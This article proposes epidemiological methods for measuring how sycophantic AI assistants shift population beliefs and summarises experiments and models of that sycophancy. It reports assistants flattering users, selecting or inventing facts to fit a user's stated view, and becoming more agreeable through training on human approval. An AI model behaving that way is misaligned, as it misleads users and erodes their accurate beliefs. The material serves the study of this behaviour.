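# Measuring small population-wide belief shifts from agreeable AI assistants with epidemiological methods

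## Why small belief shifts matter and what epidemiology offers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they have mostly studied it one conversation at a time, for instance by checking whether an assistant drops a correct answer when the user objects. A newer question is whether it also changes the beliefs of whole populations. If millions of people consult an assistant that leans slightly toward what they already think, a country's beliefs might slowly shift, by too little for any one person to notice. Epidemiology, the study of how health conditions are distributed in populations and what causes them, has long dealt with causes that have a small effect on each person but a large total effect on a country. Its methods are natural candidates for detecting such a shift, though beliefs differ in important ways from health measures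 such as blood pressure.

### Sycophancy and the mildly agreeable assistant

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Agreeing with a user who has the facts right is not sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the assistant validates something that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

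Assistants' tendency to agree with users is usually explained by how they are trained. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that score well. If the raters even slightly favor answers that side with the user, the reward model reproduces that preference and the training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that agreement grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. They then scored agreeing and correcting answers to questions in which the user pushed a mistaken view, and the agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

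However, raters' preference for agreeable answers is weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three large collections of human preferences. Raters more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but the margin ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across the collections, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. When users made an invalid moral claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23 points, while annotators in a collection built to capture diverse values slightly disfavored it. So training on human approval can make a model more agreeable, but how much depends on who judges the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

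A mildly agreeable assistant is an ordinary commercial one that leans toward the user's view without being instructed to flatter or persuade. Many experiments use something stronger. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to validate people's political views made those views more extreme. The same chatbot without such instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Most people use the second kind, so any effect on them is likely to be small.

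### The terms, applied to one belief

Suppose researchers want to know whether talking to an assistant about immigration hardens people's views on it. The *Glossary* of the CDC, the main public health agency of the United States, defines exposure as contact with a suspected cause, so anyone who has discussed immigration with an assistant has been exposed. Dose is the amount of exposure, such as two conversations or forty. The outcome is what the researchers measure, such as a person's answer six months later on a scale from 0 (open the borders) to 100 (close them).

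A cohort is a defined group that researchers follow over time, such as 5,000 adults who answer a question about immigration in January and again in December. A cohort study compares the members who had more exposure with those who had less. If views harden more after forty conversations with an assistant than after ten, and more after ten than after two, the data show a dose-response relationship. The data may still be misleading because of confounders, which influence both exposure and outcome and so create or hide an association between them. Interest in politics is a likely confounder here, since it leads people to ask assistants about immigration and can also harden their views on its own.

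Surveillance doesn't require following individuals over time. The CDC training text *Lesson 5* describes it as "continued watchfulness" through systematic data collection. A pollster who asks a new sample the same immigration question every month is doing surveillance of a belief.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. Researchers often express an effect as a fraction of the SD, which lets them compare effects measured on a 100-point scale with those on a 7-point scale. If answers to the immigration question have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 0.05 SD is 1.25 points.

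### Why a shift that small could matter

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic argument that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Doctors look for people at high risk because they naturally ask why a particular patient fell ill. In one of Rose's examples, mothers under 30 had a Down's syndrome risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of the babies with the syndrome because they had 78% of all babies. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was at least eighteen times higher, had 13% of the babies with the syndrome.

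Similar arithmetic works for beliefs. If views on immigration follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 2.28% of people are more than 2 SD above the average, a group we can call hardliners. If everyone shifts 0.05 SD in that direction, the same cutoff is only 1.95 SD above the new average, and about 2.56% of people are beyond it. A shift of 1.25 points on the scale therefore increases the number of hardliners by about an eighth, or some 2,800 per million people.

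If an assistant instead moved one person in a thousand by a full SD and had no effect on anyone else, the number of hardliners would rise by about 140 per million people. An effect that strong would have to reach about one person in fifty to match the weak effect on everybody. In a close vote, the middle of the curve matters more than its edge, and a shift of 0.05 SD across the population raises the share of people above the old midpoint from 50% to 52%.

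Rose's argument also implies that such a shift would be hard to measure. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, studies that compare individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would still vary. Similarly, within Scotland, where all the water is soft, softness had no visible relation to deaths from heart disease. The relation appeared only when researchers compared towns across the whole United Kingdom. If everyone in a country used an equally agreeable assistant, comparing users would identify the people who are easily swayed but miss the assistant's influence. Evidence of that influence would have to come from differences between populations or changes over time.

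Rose later extended the argument to mental health in *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* (1993), reporting from American survey data that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression may arise in people whose scores fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. The argument is harder to extend to beliefs, because mild depression burdens the person who has it, whereas an opinion 1.25 points firmer than last year's need not hurt anyone. For beliefs, Rose's reasoning is strong mainly where the consequences depend on how many people act a certain way, as with an election or a vaccination rate.

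### Average, spread and extremes

The worked example moved the whole curve sideways, and Rose thought populations usually change this way. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) tested this on samples from 52 populations in 32 countries. A population's average predicted its share of extreme cases, with correlations from 0.78 for salt intake to 0.97 for alcohol. Rose and Day concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole".

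Body weight has not shifted evenly within populations. Razak and Corsi (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, used repeated surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. For each unit that median body mass index rose, the 95th percentile rose by about 1.6 units and the 5th percentile by about 0.6. In Bangladesh between 1996 and 2007, the 5th percentile hardly moved (15.6 to 15.5), while the 95th rose from 24.9 to 28.1. Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian (2016), in *The Idea of Uniform Change*, argue from such evidence that averages alone may not capture how a population changes.

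Agreeable assistants give a stronger reason to expect that beliefs won't shift uniformly. An assistant that sides with each user should make supporters of immigration more supportive and opponents more opposed. The average could stay the same while the country becomes more divided. Belief drift, a gradual change in the distribution of a population's beliefs, can therefore appear as a shifted average, a wider spread or more people at the extremes, and each looks different in the data. The table applies a small change of each kind to a normal curve.

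| Change | Average | SD | Share beyond the old upper 2 SD mark | Share beyond the old lower 2 SD mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| Everyone moves up 0.05 SD | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.56% | 2.02% |
| Everyone moves 5% further from the middle | 0 | 1.05 | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| One person in 100 moves a full SD outward | 0 | 1.01 | 2.41% | 2.41% |

The third row is the main concern with sycophancy. People move about as far on average as in the second row (0.04 SD), and both extremes grow by a quarter, but a poll that reported only the average would find no change. In the last row even the spread barely changes, so a researcher would have to count the people at the extremes to detect the change.

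"Polarization" is too loose a word here. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena that go by the name. Two broad kinds recur in research on AI. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a question, and affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side, however far apart the sides are on issues. Researchers speak of divergence when people who start on opposite sides end up further apart, and of convergence when they end up closer together.

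### An epidemiology of AI

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to treat AI as something epidemiologists should study. It is about health, but most of its scheme also applies to beliefs.

The main distinction, between ambient and personal exposure, comes from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the pollution in the surrounding air, and personal exposure is the amount an individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use it directly, such as by asking a chatbot for advice. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they choose it, through the algorithms that rank their search results and fill their feeds, and through institutions and other people who use AI. A man who has never used a chatbot may still argue about immigration every Sunday with a sister who rehearses her case with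 one, so he is a poor "unexposed" comparison for her. This is another case of Rose's problem, because fewer unexposed people remain for comparison as ambient exposure spreads.

Parikh and colleagues also list four places that AI can occupy in a causal account. It can be the exposure, as when a year of chatbot use changes an opinion. It can be a confounder, as when a recommendation algorithm shows someone angry stories about immigration that both harden their views and prompt them to ask an assistant questions. It can be a mediator, which lies between an earlier cause and the outcome. Partisan news might lead a viewer to ask a loaded question, and the assistant's agreement might then fix the belief in place. It can also be an effect modifier, which changes the strength of another cause, for instance if a campaign advertisement works better on people whose assistant later agrees with it. If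 a researcher adjusts for the assistant as a confounder when it is really a mediator, the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. Parikh and colleagues concede that the mediator and effect modifier roles are still hypotheses without direct evidence.

Parikh and colleagues object that existing research consists largely of short experiments on a single task. They compare this to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory, which can reveal a mechanism but cannot show the effects of eating that way for years. The comparison is fair up to a point. A single session cannot show whether its effect fades within days or builds up over hundreds of sessions, and the difference would be large for a population. But single-meal studies do establish that food affects the blood, and without equivalent studies of assistants, researchers would have little idea what to look for in a long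 cohort study. In addition to short experiments, Parikh and colleagues want cohorts with repeated measures of AI use, and natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a new regulation or a model update changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use even to health.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

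Unlike soot, which is the same for everyone who breathes it, an assistant adapts to each user. Sycophancy depends on this adaptation, so an assistant may encourage two people with equal hours of use in opposite directions. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Daily chatbot use is therefore a different treatment for each user, and hours of use are a poor measure of dose. A study that pooled all users and looked for a common direction of change could miss a real effect.

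The exposure can also change without notice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it began to reverse the update three days after the rollout finished. A cohort member who reported "using ChatGPT every day" that month had in effect used two different products. This complicates a cohort study, but an abrupt change that users did not choose could also serve as a natural experiment.

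The last difference is that AI may do good, and Parikh and colleagues warn against treating its use as a disease. Benefits might appear at moderate doses and harms at extreme ones. The CDC defines dose-response as an association that consistently rises or falls with dose, so a curve that rises and then falls does not meet that definition, and a straight line fitted to it can be flat. People also often disagree about which direction of belief change is good. More soot in the lungs is worse for everyone, but a shift of 0.05 SD in beliefs about vaccine safety can leave a population better or worse informed, depending on its direction, and on immigration the evidence may not settle which direction is better.

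## What a conversation with an agreeable assistant does to beliefs

Experiments on agreeable assistants seem to contradict each other. In some, people became more extreme or more sure of themselves, but in one of the broadest, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together. Much of the contradiction arises because the experiments compared the assistant with different things.

A woman who starts at 70 on the immigration scale might end at 73 after talking to a chatbot instructed to agree with her, at 65 after one instructed to argue, at 69 after an ordinary assistant, and at 70 if she talked to nobody. An experimenter who compared only the agreeing and arguing chatbots would correctly report a difference of 8 points, but the ordinary assistant would soften her view by one point compared with talking to nobody. For a whole population, the relevant comparison is between using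 an ordinary assistant and whatever people would otherwise have done, which may be nothing, a web search or a talk with a friend.

### Agreement compared with disagreement

The most striking effects come from comparing a chatbot that sides with the user to one that doesn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a user to be in the wrong in a quarrel, the models still sided with the user 51% of the time.

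Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read one reply that either endorsed their behavior or sided with the forum against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt about 1.0 point more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologize or make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to make amends.

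The agreeing chatbot in the live experiment was realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, but the disapproving chatbot was unrealistic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as tacit approval. The experiments therefore show that it matters whether an assistant takes a person's side, but not how the same person would have felt after a night's sleep, or after complaining about the quarrel to a friend who also agreed.

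*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics. They involved 3,285 people and included more neutral conditions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the unmodified chatbot, one with a version told to validate participants' views, and one with a version told to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

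Validation made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, and questioning reduced both. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, but this doesn't rule out a small effect. If the four groups in the first experiment were of equal size, each had about 270 people, and a comparison of that size can easily miss a shift of 0.05 SD.

The third experiment (1,183 people) separated the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of its warmth. Some versions gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. An assistant that stopped complimenting users could therefore still make their views more extreme and more certain if it kept choosing facts that support their side.

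### An ordinary assistant compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) came closest to the comparison that a population study needs. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Other economists had assembled nearly the same set for an earlier study, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick problems to suit a hypothesis. The decisions included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to invest in a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation.

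Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without chatting. For the rest, they first chatted for around three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these chatbots had instructions meant to reproduce the style of ChatGPT, and the other half had the same instructions plus a request to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

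The ordinary version was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 SD apart. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly 0.1 SD toward the other. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 SD, which was indistinguishable from zero, but it did not push the groups apart.

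Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, what effect a sycophantic assistant would have, and 82% expected it to move people's choices further apart. The survey had mentioned sycophancy just beforehand, which may have influenced some of the answers.

The 0.22 SD figure is probably too high. Three of the 30 decisions offered only two options, and in those decisions any added randomness automatically pulls the two camps' averages together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the convergence shrank to 0.13 or 0.14 SD. Convergence was also smallest for the moral decisions, which include the inflation policy and are the closest in the set to politics. The estimate for them was 0.07 SD, with an equally large standard error. The difference between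 moral and other decisions could be chance, but 0.22 SD is still not a sound estimate of how much assistants affect political beliefs.

Information seems to explain much of the convergence. When a decision had a correct answer, the ordinary chat reduced participants' errors by 0.12 SD. The camps also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Flattery predicted the outcome less well than the balance of arguments did, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found when they separated facts from validation.

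Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their 30 decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none matched the exaggerated version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. However, the comparison covers only first replies to users the models knew nothing about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when a model had a profile of the user, so an assistant that remembers months of conversation may be more sycophantic than this comparison suggests.

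Something similar may happen in politics. The data editor of the Financial Times argued that AIs tend to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment, as Semafor reported in *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). If so, opposite sides would move closer together even if the assistant flattered both. The average belief would also shift wherever the public and the experts disagree, so convergence and belief drift can occur together.

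### An ordinary assistant compared with other sources

People who don't ask an assistant a political question may well look up the answer instead. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared using an assistant with searching the internet. They first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the British general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one for political information relevant to their vote, or about 13% of all eligible voters.

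In the trial that followed, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these topics, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by nearly the same amount with either tool. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Since the interval extends beyond that range, the trial rules out a large difference but not a small one.

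Research also moved people toward progressive positions, and again it did so about equally with a chatbot and with a search engine. Without the search group, the shift would have looked like an effect of AI. (Whether models have a political slant of their own is a separate question.)

A further trial with 1,711 people tested GPT-4o with instructions either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These versions changed beliefs no more than the ordinary one. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but the tasks were different. People checking factual claims may be less swayed by an agreeable assistant than people discussing their stance on abortion. The trial's measure of extremism was also poorly suited to detecting hardening, because it counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale and so missed anyone who moved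 from 6 to 7. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain summary of the work, adds that the patterns may change as new models come out.

People choose both their search terms and what to read, so search results are not fully impartial. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a stricter standard, evidence that takes no account of what the user believes. Their 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right.

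One group got triples of random even numbers from a fixed list, which soon contradicted the narrower guesses. Another got triples from GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which ones to choose. With random triples, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% with GPT-5.1. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence fell by 57 points with random triples and rose by 5 with GPT-5.1. Results were similar with a chatbot told to pick triples that fit the user's guess, as 8.4% of people found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

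Participants whose chatbot was told to praise them, but given no instructions about triples, did no worse than those with the ordinary chatbot, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Here too, the harm appears to come from the choice of evidence rather than the warmth. But the fivefold difference comes from a comparison with an ideal, since newspapers and friends don't supply random samples of the truth, and no group in the experiment worked without an AI agent. The puzzle was also abstract, and nobody's identity depended on the answer.

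### Why the results differ

| Study | Assistant | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Agreeing about as often as commercial products | Disapproving chatbot | Feeling in the right | 1.0 point higher out of 7 |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Other chatbots, or a chat about pets | Political attitudes | More extreme, more certain |
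| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Other chatbots, or a chat about pets | Political attitudes | No significant change in extremity |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random evidence | Finding a rule | 5.9% against 29.5% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ordinary | Web search | Belief in true and false claims | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Choices | Camps 0.22 SD closer |
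| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chat | Choices | No significant change |

The choice of comparison matters in Conlon and Schwardmann's own data. If they had compared only their two chatbots, without the group that didn't chat, they would have found that people ended about 0.18 SD further apart with the more sycophantic one. They could have published this as evidence that sycophancy polarizes, which would have been correct but misleading about the effect of talking to an assistant at all.

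Findings on what users like also depend on the comparison. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were about 13% more inclined to return to an agreeing chatbot than to a disapproving one, and Rathje and colleagues' participants also preferred agreement to challenge. But when Conlon and Schwardmann offered people a choice between ordinary and extra sycophancy, they found the extra kind slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to want agreement only up to a point, which affects the dose they will choose.

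The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot did not change people's choices, but it made the two camps diverge by 0.12 SD in their confidence that their initial leaning was right. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect, but both versions made people surer that they had decided well. The experiments therefore disagree less about certainty than about positions. A survey that measures only people's positions on immigration could miss a change in how firmly they hold them.

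The effect of agreement also depends on who it comes from. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a Democrat or a Republican who either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Conversations reduced polarization when they defied expectations, with the model disagreeing as a member of the participant's own party or agreeing as a member of the other party. The result doesn't transfer directly to commercial assistants, which usually have no declared party, but it gives reason not to assume that agreement is polarizing in itself.

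### How a rational user can spiral

Some users have become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this can happen to a rational user. The user in its mathematical model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She can still be misled if she is mistaken about where her evidence comes from.

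The user starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the view she has just voiced.
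4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds in favor of one view by 1.5, so 12 more reports for one view than for the other take her from 50% to above 99% confidence in it. The danger is that if early reports happen to favor the false view, she voices it more often and receives more support for it, which leads her to voice it still more often. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply, half of the users reached 99% confidence in the false view. Even when it was sycophantic in only one reply in ten, significantly more users reached that level than with an impartial chatbot.

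Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps, but a chatbot that never lies can still give a misled user more support than she should get by choosing which facts to report. If it has two facts, and each has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, there is a 64% chance that at least one does and is available to report. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy but didn't tell her how often the chatbot used it, so she had to estimate that rate from the conversation while also judging the vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot that could invent facts was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of its replies. At high rates, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Selected true facts were more effective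 than invented ones against this informed user because selection is harder to detect.

The model leaves out other influences on the user, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a skeptical relative, and assumes she starts with no opinion. A stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The model does show that even a user who reasons well can spiral, which suggests that gullible people are not the only ones at risk.

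Batista and Griffiths start from similar assumptions and derive a result that matters more for surveys. If 1,000 people each thought a claim had a 60% chance of being true, about 600 would put the claim to a chatbot and 400 would put its opposite. If the chatbot then gave each person evidence that fit what they said, the 600 would eventually become sure the claim is true and the 400 sure it is false. Average belief would still be 60%, so the population would have learned nothing, but people who used to agree would now be split.

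### How users might discount agreement

Why, then, did choices converge in the experiment with the no-chat group? Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect a chatbot to agree and allow for it, much as readers of a job reference allow for its praise. In their model, two users start with different estimates of some quantity. The chatbot has its own imperfect information about it, which it shifts toward each user's leaning by a certain amount, the slant. Each user subtracts the slant she expects and moves part of the way toward what remains. If w is the weight she gives to the advice, the result is:

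change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − starting gap]

A supporter of immigration might start at 30 on an opinion scale and an opponent at 70, with each giving a chatbot's advice a weight of 10%. If both expect the chatbot to slant its advice toward their own view and correctly discount the slant, the 40-point gap between them shrinks by 4 points. If the chatbot leans 10 points further toward each person's view than they expect, the gap shrinks by only 2. The gap widens only if the unexpected slant exceeds 20 points, half the initial gap.

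By that threshold, an unexpected slant of just over 2 points is enough to move two people at 48 and 52 further apart. The same assistant could bring committed opponents closer together while pushing nearly undecided people toward opposite sides.

The evidence that people discount agreement is mixed. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 SD, against 0.10 SD for the others, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experience had taught them what to expect. But regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. The results with the more sycophantic chatbot fit this second explanation better. If the less experienced users had underestimated the slant, they should have converged less with that chatbot too, but both groups converged by 0.03 SD.

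Other experiments suggest that people often don't notice the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. People might still discount agreement without being aware of it. But the chatbot gave both camps some information they didn't have, and this simpler explanation may be enough to account for the convergence.

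The two theories may be compatible because they describe different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's model describes the average gap between users' beliefs after one piece of advice, while Chandra and colleagues count the users who end up in the far tail after a hundred. Most users' beliefs could converge while a few become extreme, and a study that measured only the average gap would detect the convergence but miss the extreme cases.

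### How large an effect to look for

The experiments allow a rough guess at the population-wide shift. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, each camp moved inward by 0.07 to 0.11 SD, depending on how one treats the two-option decisions. If political conversations worked equally well, 13% of voters had one, as in the British survey, and the effect lasted, each camp's average would move by about 0.01 SD. That is roughly a quarter of a point on the immigration scale, and a fifth of the 0.05 SD shift that would change the number of hardliners by an eighth.

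Every step of this calculation is uncertain. The political experiments found no clear effect of ordinary assistants on attitudes, so the true effect of one conversation could be zero or slightly in the opposite direction. More people use assistants now than in 2024, and many of them have hundreds of conversations a year. Trials lasting weeks are needed to test whether the effects add up. Because even the direction of the effect is uncertain, a population study has to be able to detect convergence as well as divergence, and it should measure how certain people are as well as what position they hold.

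## Measuring how much agreement people receive

The estimate of 0.01 SD assumed that everyone who had discussed politics with an assistant was equally exposed. A study that compares more exposed people with less exposed ones has to measure how exposed each person is. Hours of use is the easiest measure but a poor one, because a programmer may spend six hours a day with an assistant and never mention immigration.

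People who use chatbots at the same rate often use them for different things. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 43% used chatbots several times a day. Only 8% asked that often for advice on personal decisions, and 12% never did.

### A formula for dose

A better measure starts with the conversations that touch the belief in question. It then asks how much the assistant agreed beyond what the evidence warranted, and how much notice the user took:

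dose = conversations that touch the belief × excess agreement in each × weight the user gives the assistant

Excess agreement is the rate at which an assistant sides with users minus a neutral rate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on two-option questions in which the user first states a view. On one set of questions, the model sided with the user 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. Using the accuracy-first rate as neutral gives an excess of about 17 percentage points, or 0.17. Using 50% gives 0.22 instead, so researchers have to choose a neutral rate before comparing how much excess agreement people receive.

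The weight is the same w as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the fraction of the way a user moves toward the advice.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1,000 conversations a year with the same assistant. Ana mostly uses it to write code and occasionally asks neutral questions about immigration. Ben argues with it about immigration nearly every week, has the memory feature on, and trusts its answers more than Ana does. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

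| | Conversations on immigration | Excess agreement | Weight | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Ben | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Ben's dose is 64 times Ana's, although they would fall in the same category on a survey question about frequency of use. A dose of 0.80 is slightly less than the dose from one conversation in which the agreement was wholly unwarranted and the user fully accepted it.

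The formula assumes that the fortieth conversation counts as much as the first, but later conversations may count for more or less. It also gives the size of Ben's dose without a direction. Agreement pushes him toward whichever side he already favors, so researchers need to record his starting position too.

A more serious limitation is that the formula measures agreement but not information. Information is probably why ordinary chats brought opposing camps closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. A study should therefore include the plain count of relevant conversations as a separate variable. Otherwise it may attribute the effects of information to agreement, or miss an effect of agreement because information canceled it out.

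Naveed and Fain's experiment with 200 people gives some idea of what removing the excess does. Participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They changed their opinion ratings about equally often with the ordinary version (38% of discussions) and the accuracy-first version (36%). But their confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first version (14% of discussions) than with the ordinary one (4%). The overall comparison of confidence losses was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

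### Who uses assistants, and how rarely for politics

Parikh and colleagues analyzed a 2025 AmeriSpeak survey of 1,163 American adults and found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Use rose with education. About 20% of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used it, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Heavy users and non-users therefore differ in schooling as well as in AI use.

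Most of this use has nothing to do with politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. The share was 3.3% in WildChat, a collection from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to publication, and 18.7% among conversations that people had shared by link. Zu defined politics broadly enough to include help with a government form. Users asked for information or an explanation in nearly two thirds of the political messages, and expressed an opinion or argued in only 9%.

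The dose formula needs the share of conversations in which users state a political position, which is smaller still, because an assistant can't side with a view it doesn't know about. In WildChat, users stated a position in 8.2% of political conversations, or about one in 370 of all conversations. At that rate, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would state a political position in fewer than three of them. The British survey's 13% is a share of voters rather than conversations, so it doesn't conflict with these figures. None of these collections is a representative sample, but together the figures suggest that on any single political question, most users receive almost no dose and a few receive a large one.

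The timing of measurement also matters. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, political conversations in the United States contained more opinions, stronger emotion and more extreme positions, with no comparable change elsewhere. Researchers who measured exposure only in a politically quiet month would miss the weeks when people express more and stronger opinions to the assistant.

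### Why one product is many exposures

Counting only the positions users state may understate their dose of agreement, because an assistant with a memory can infer what they think. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either the conversations or a memory profile made from them. With a profile, excessive agreement in personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1.

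The same team asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations leaned further toward a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

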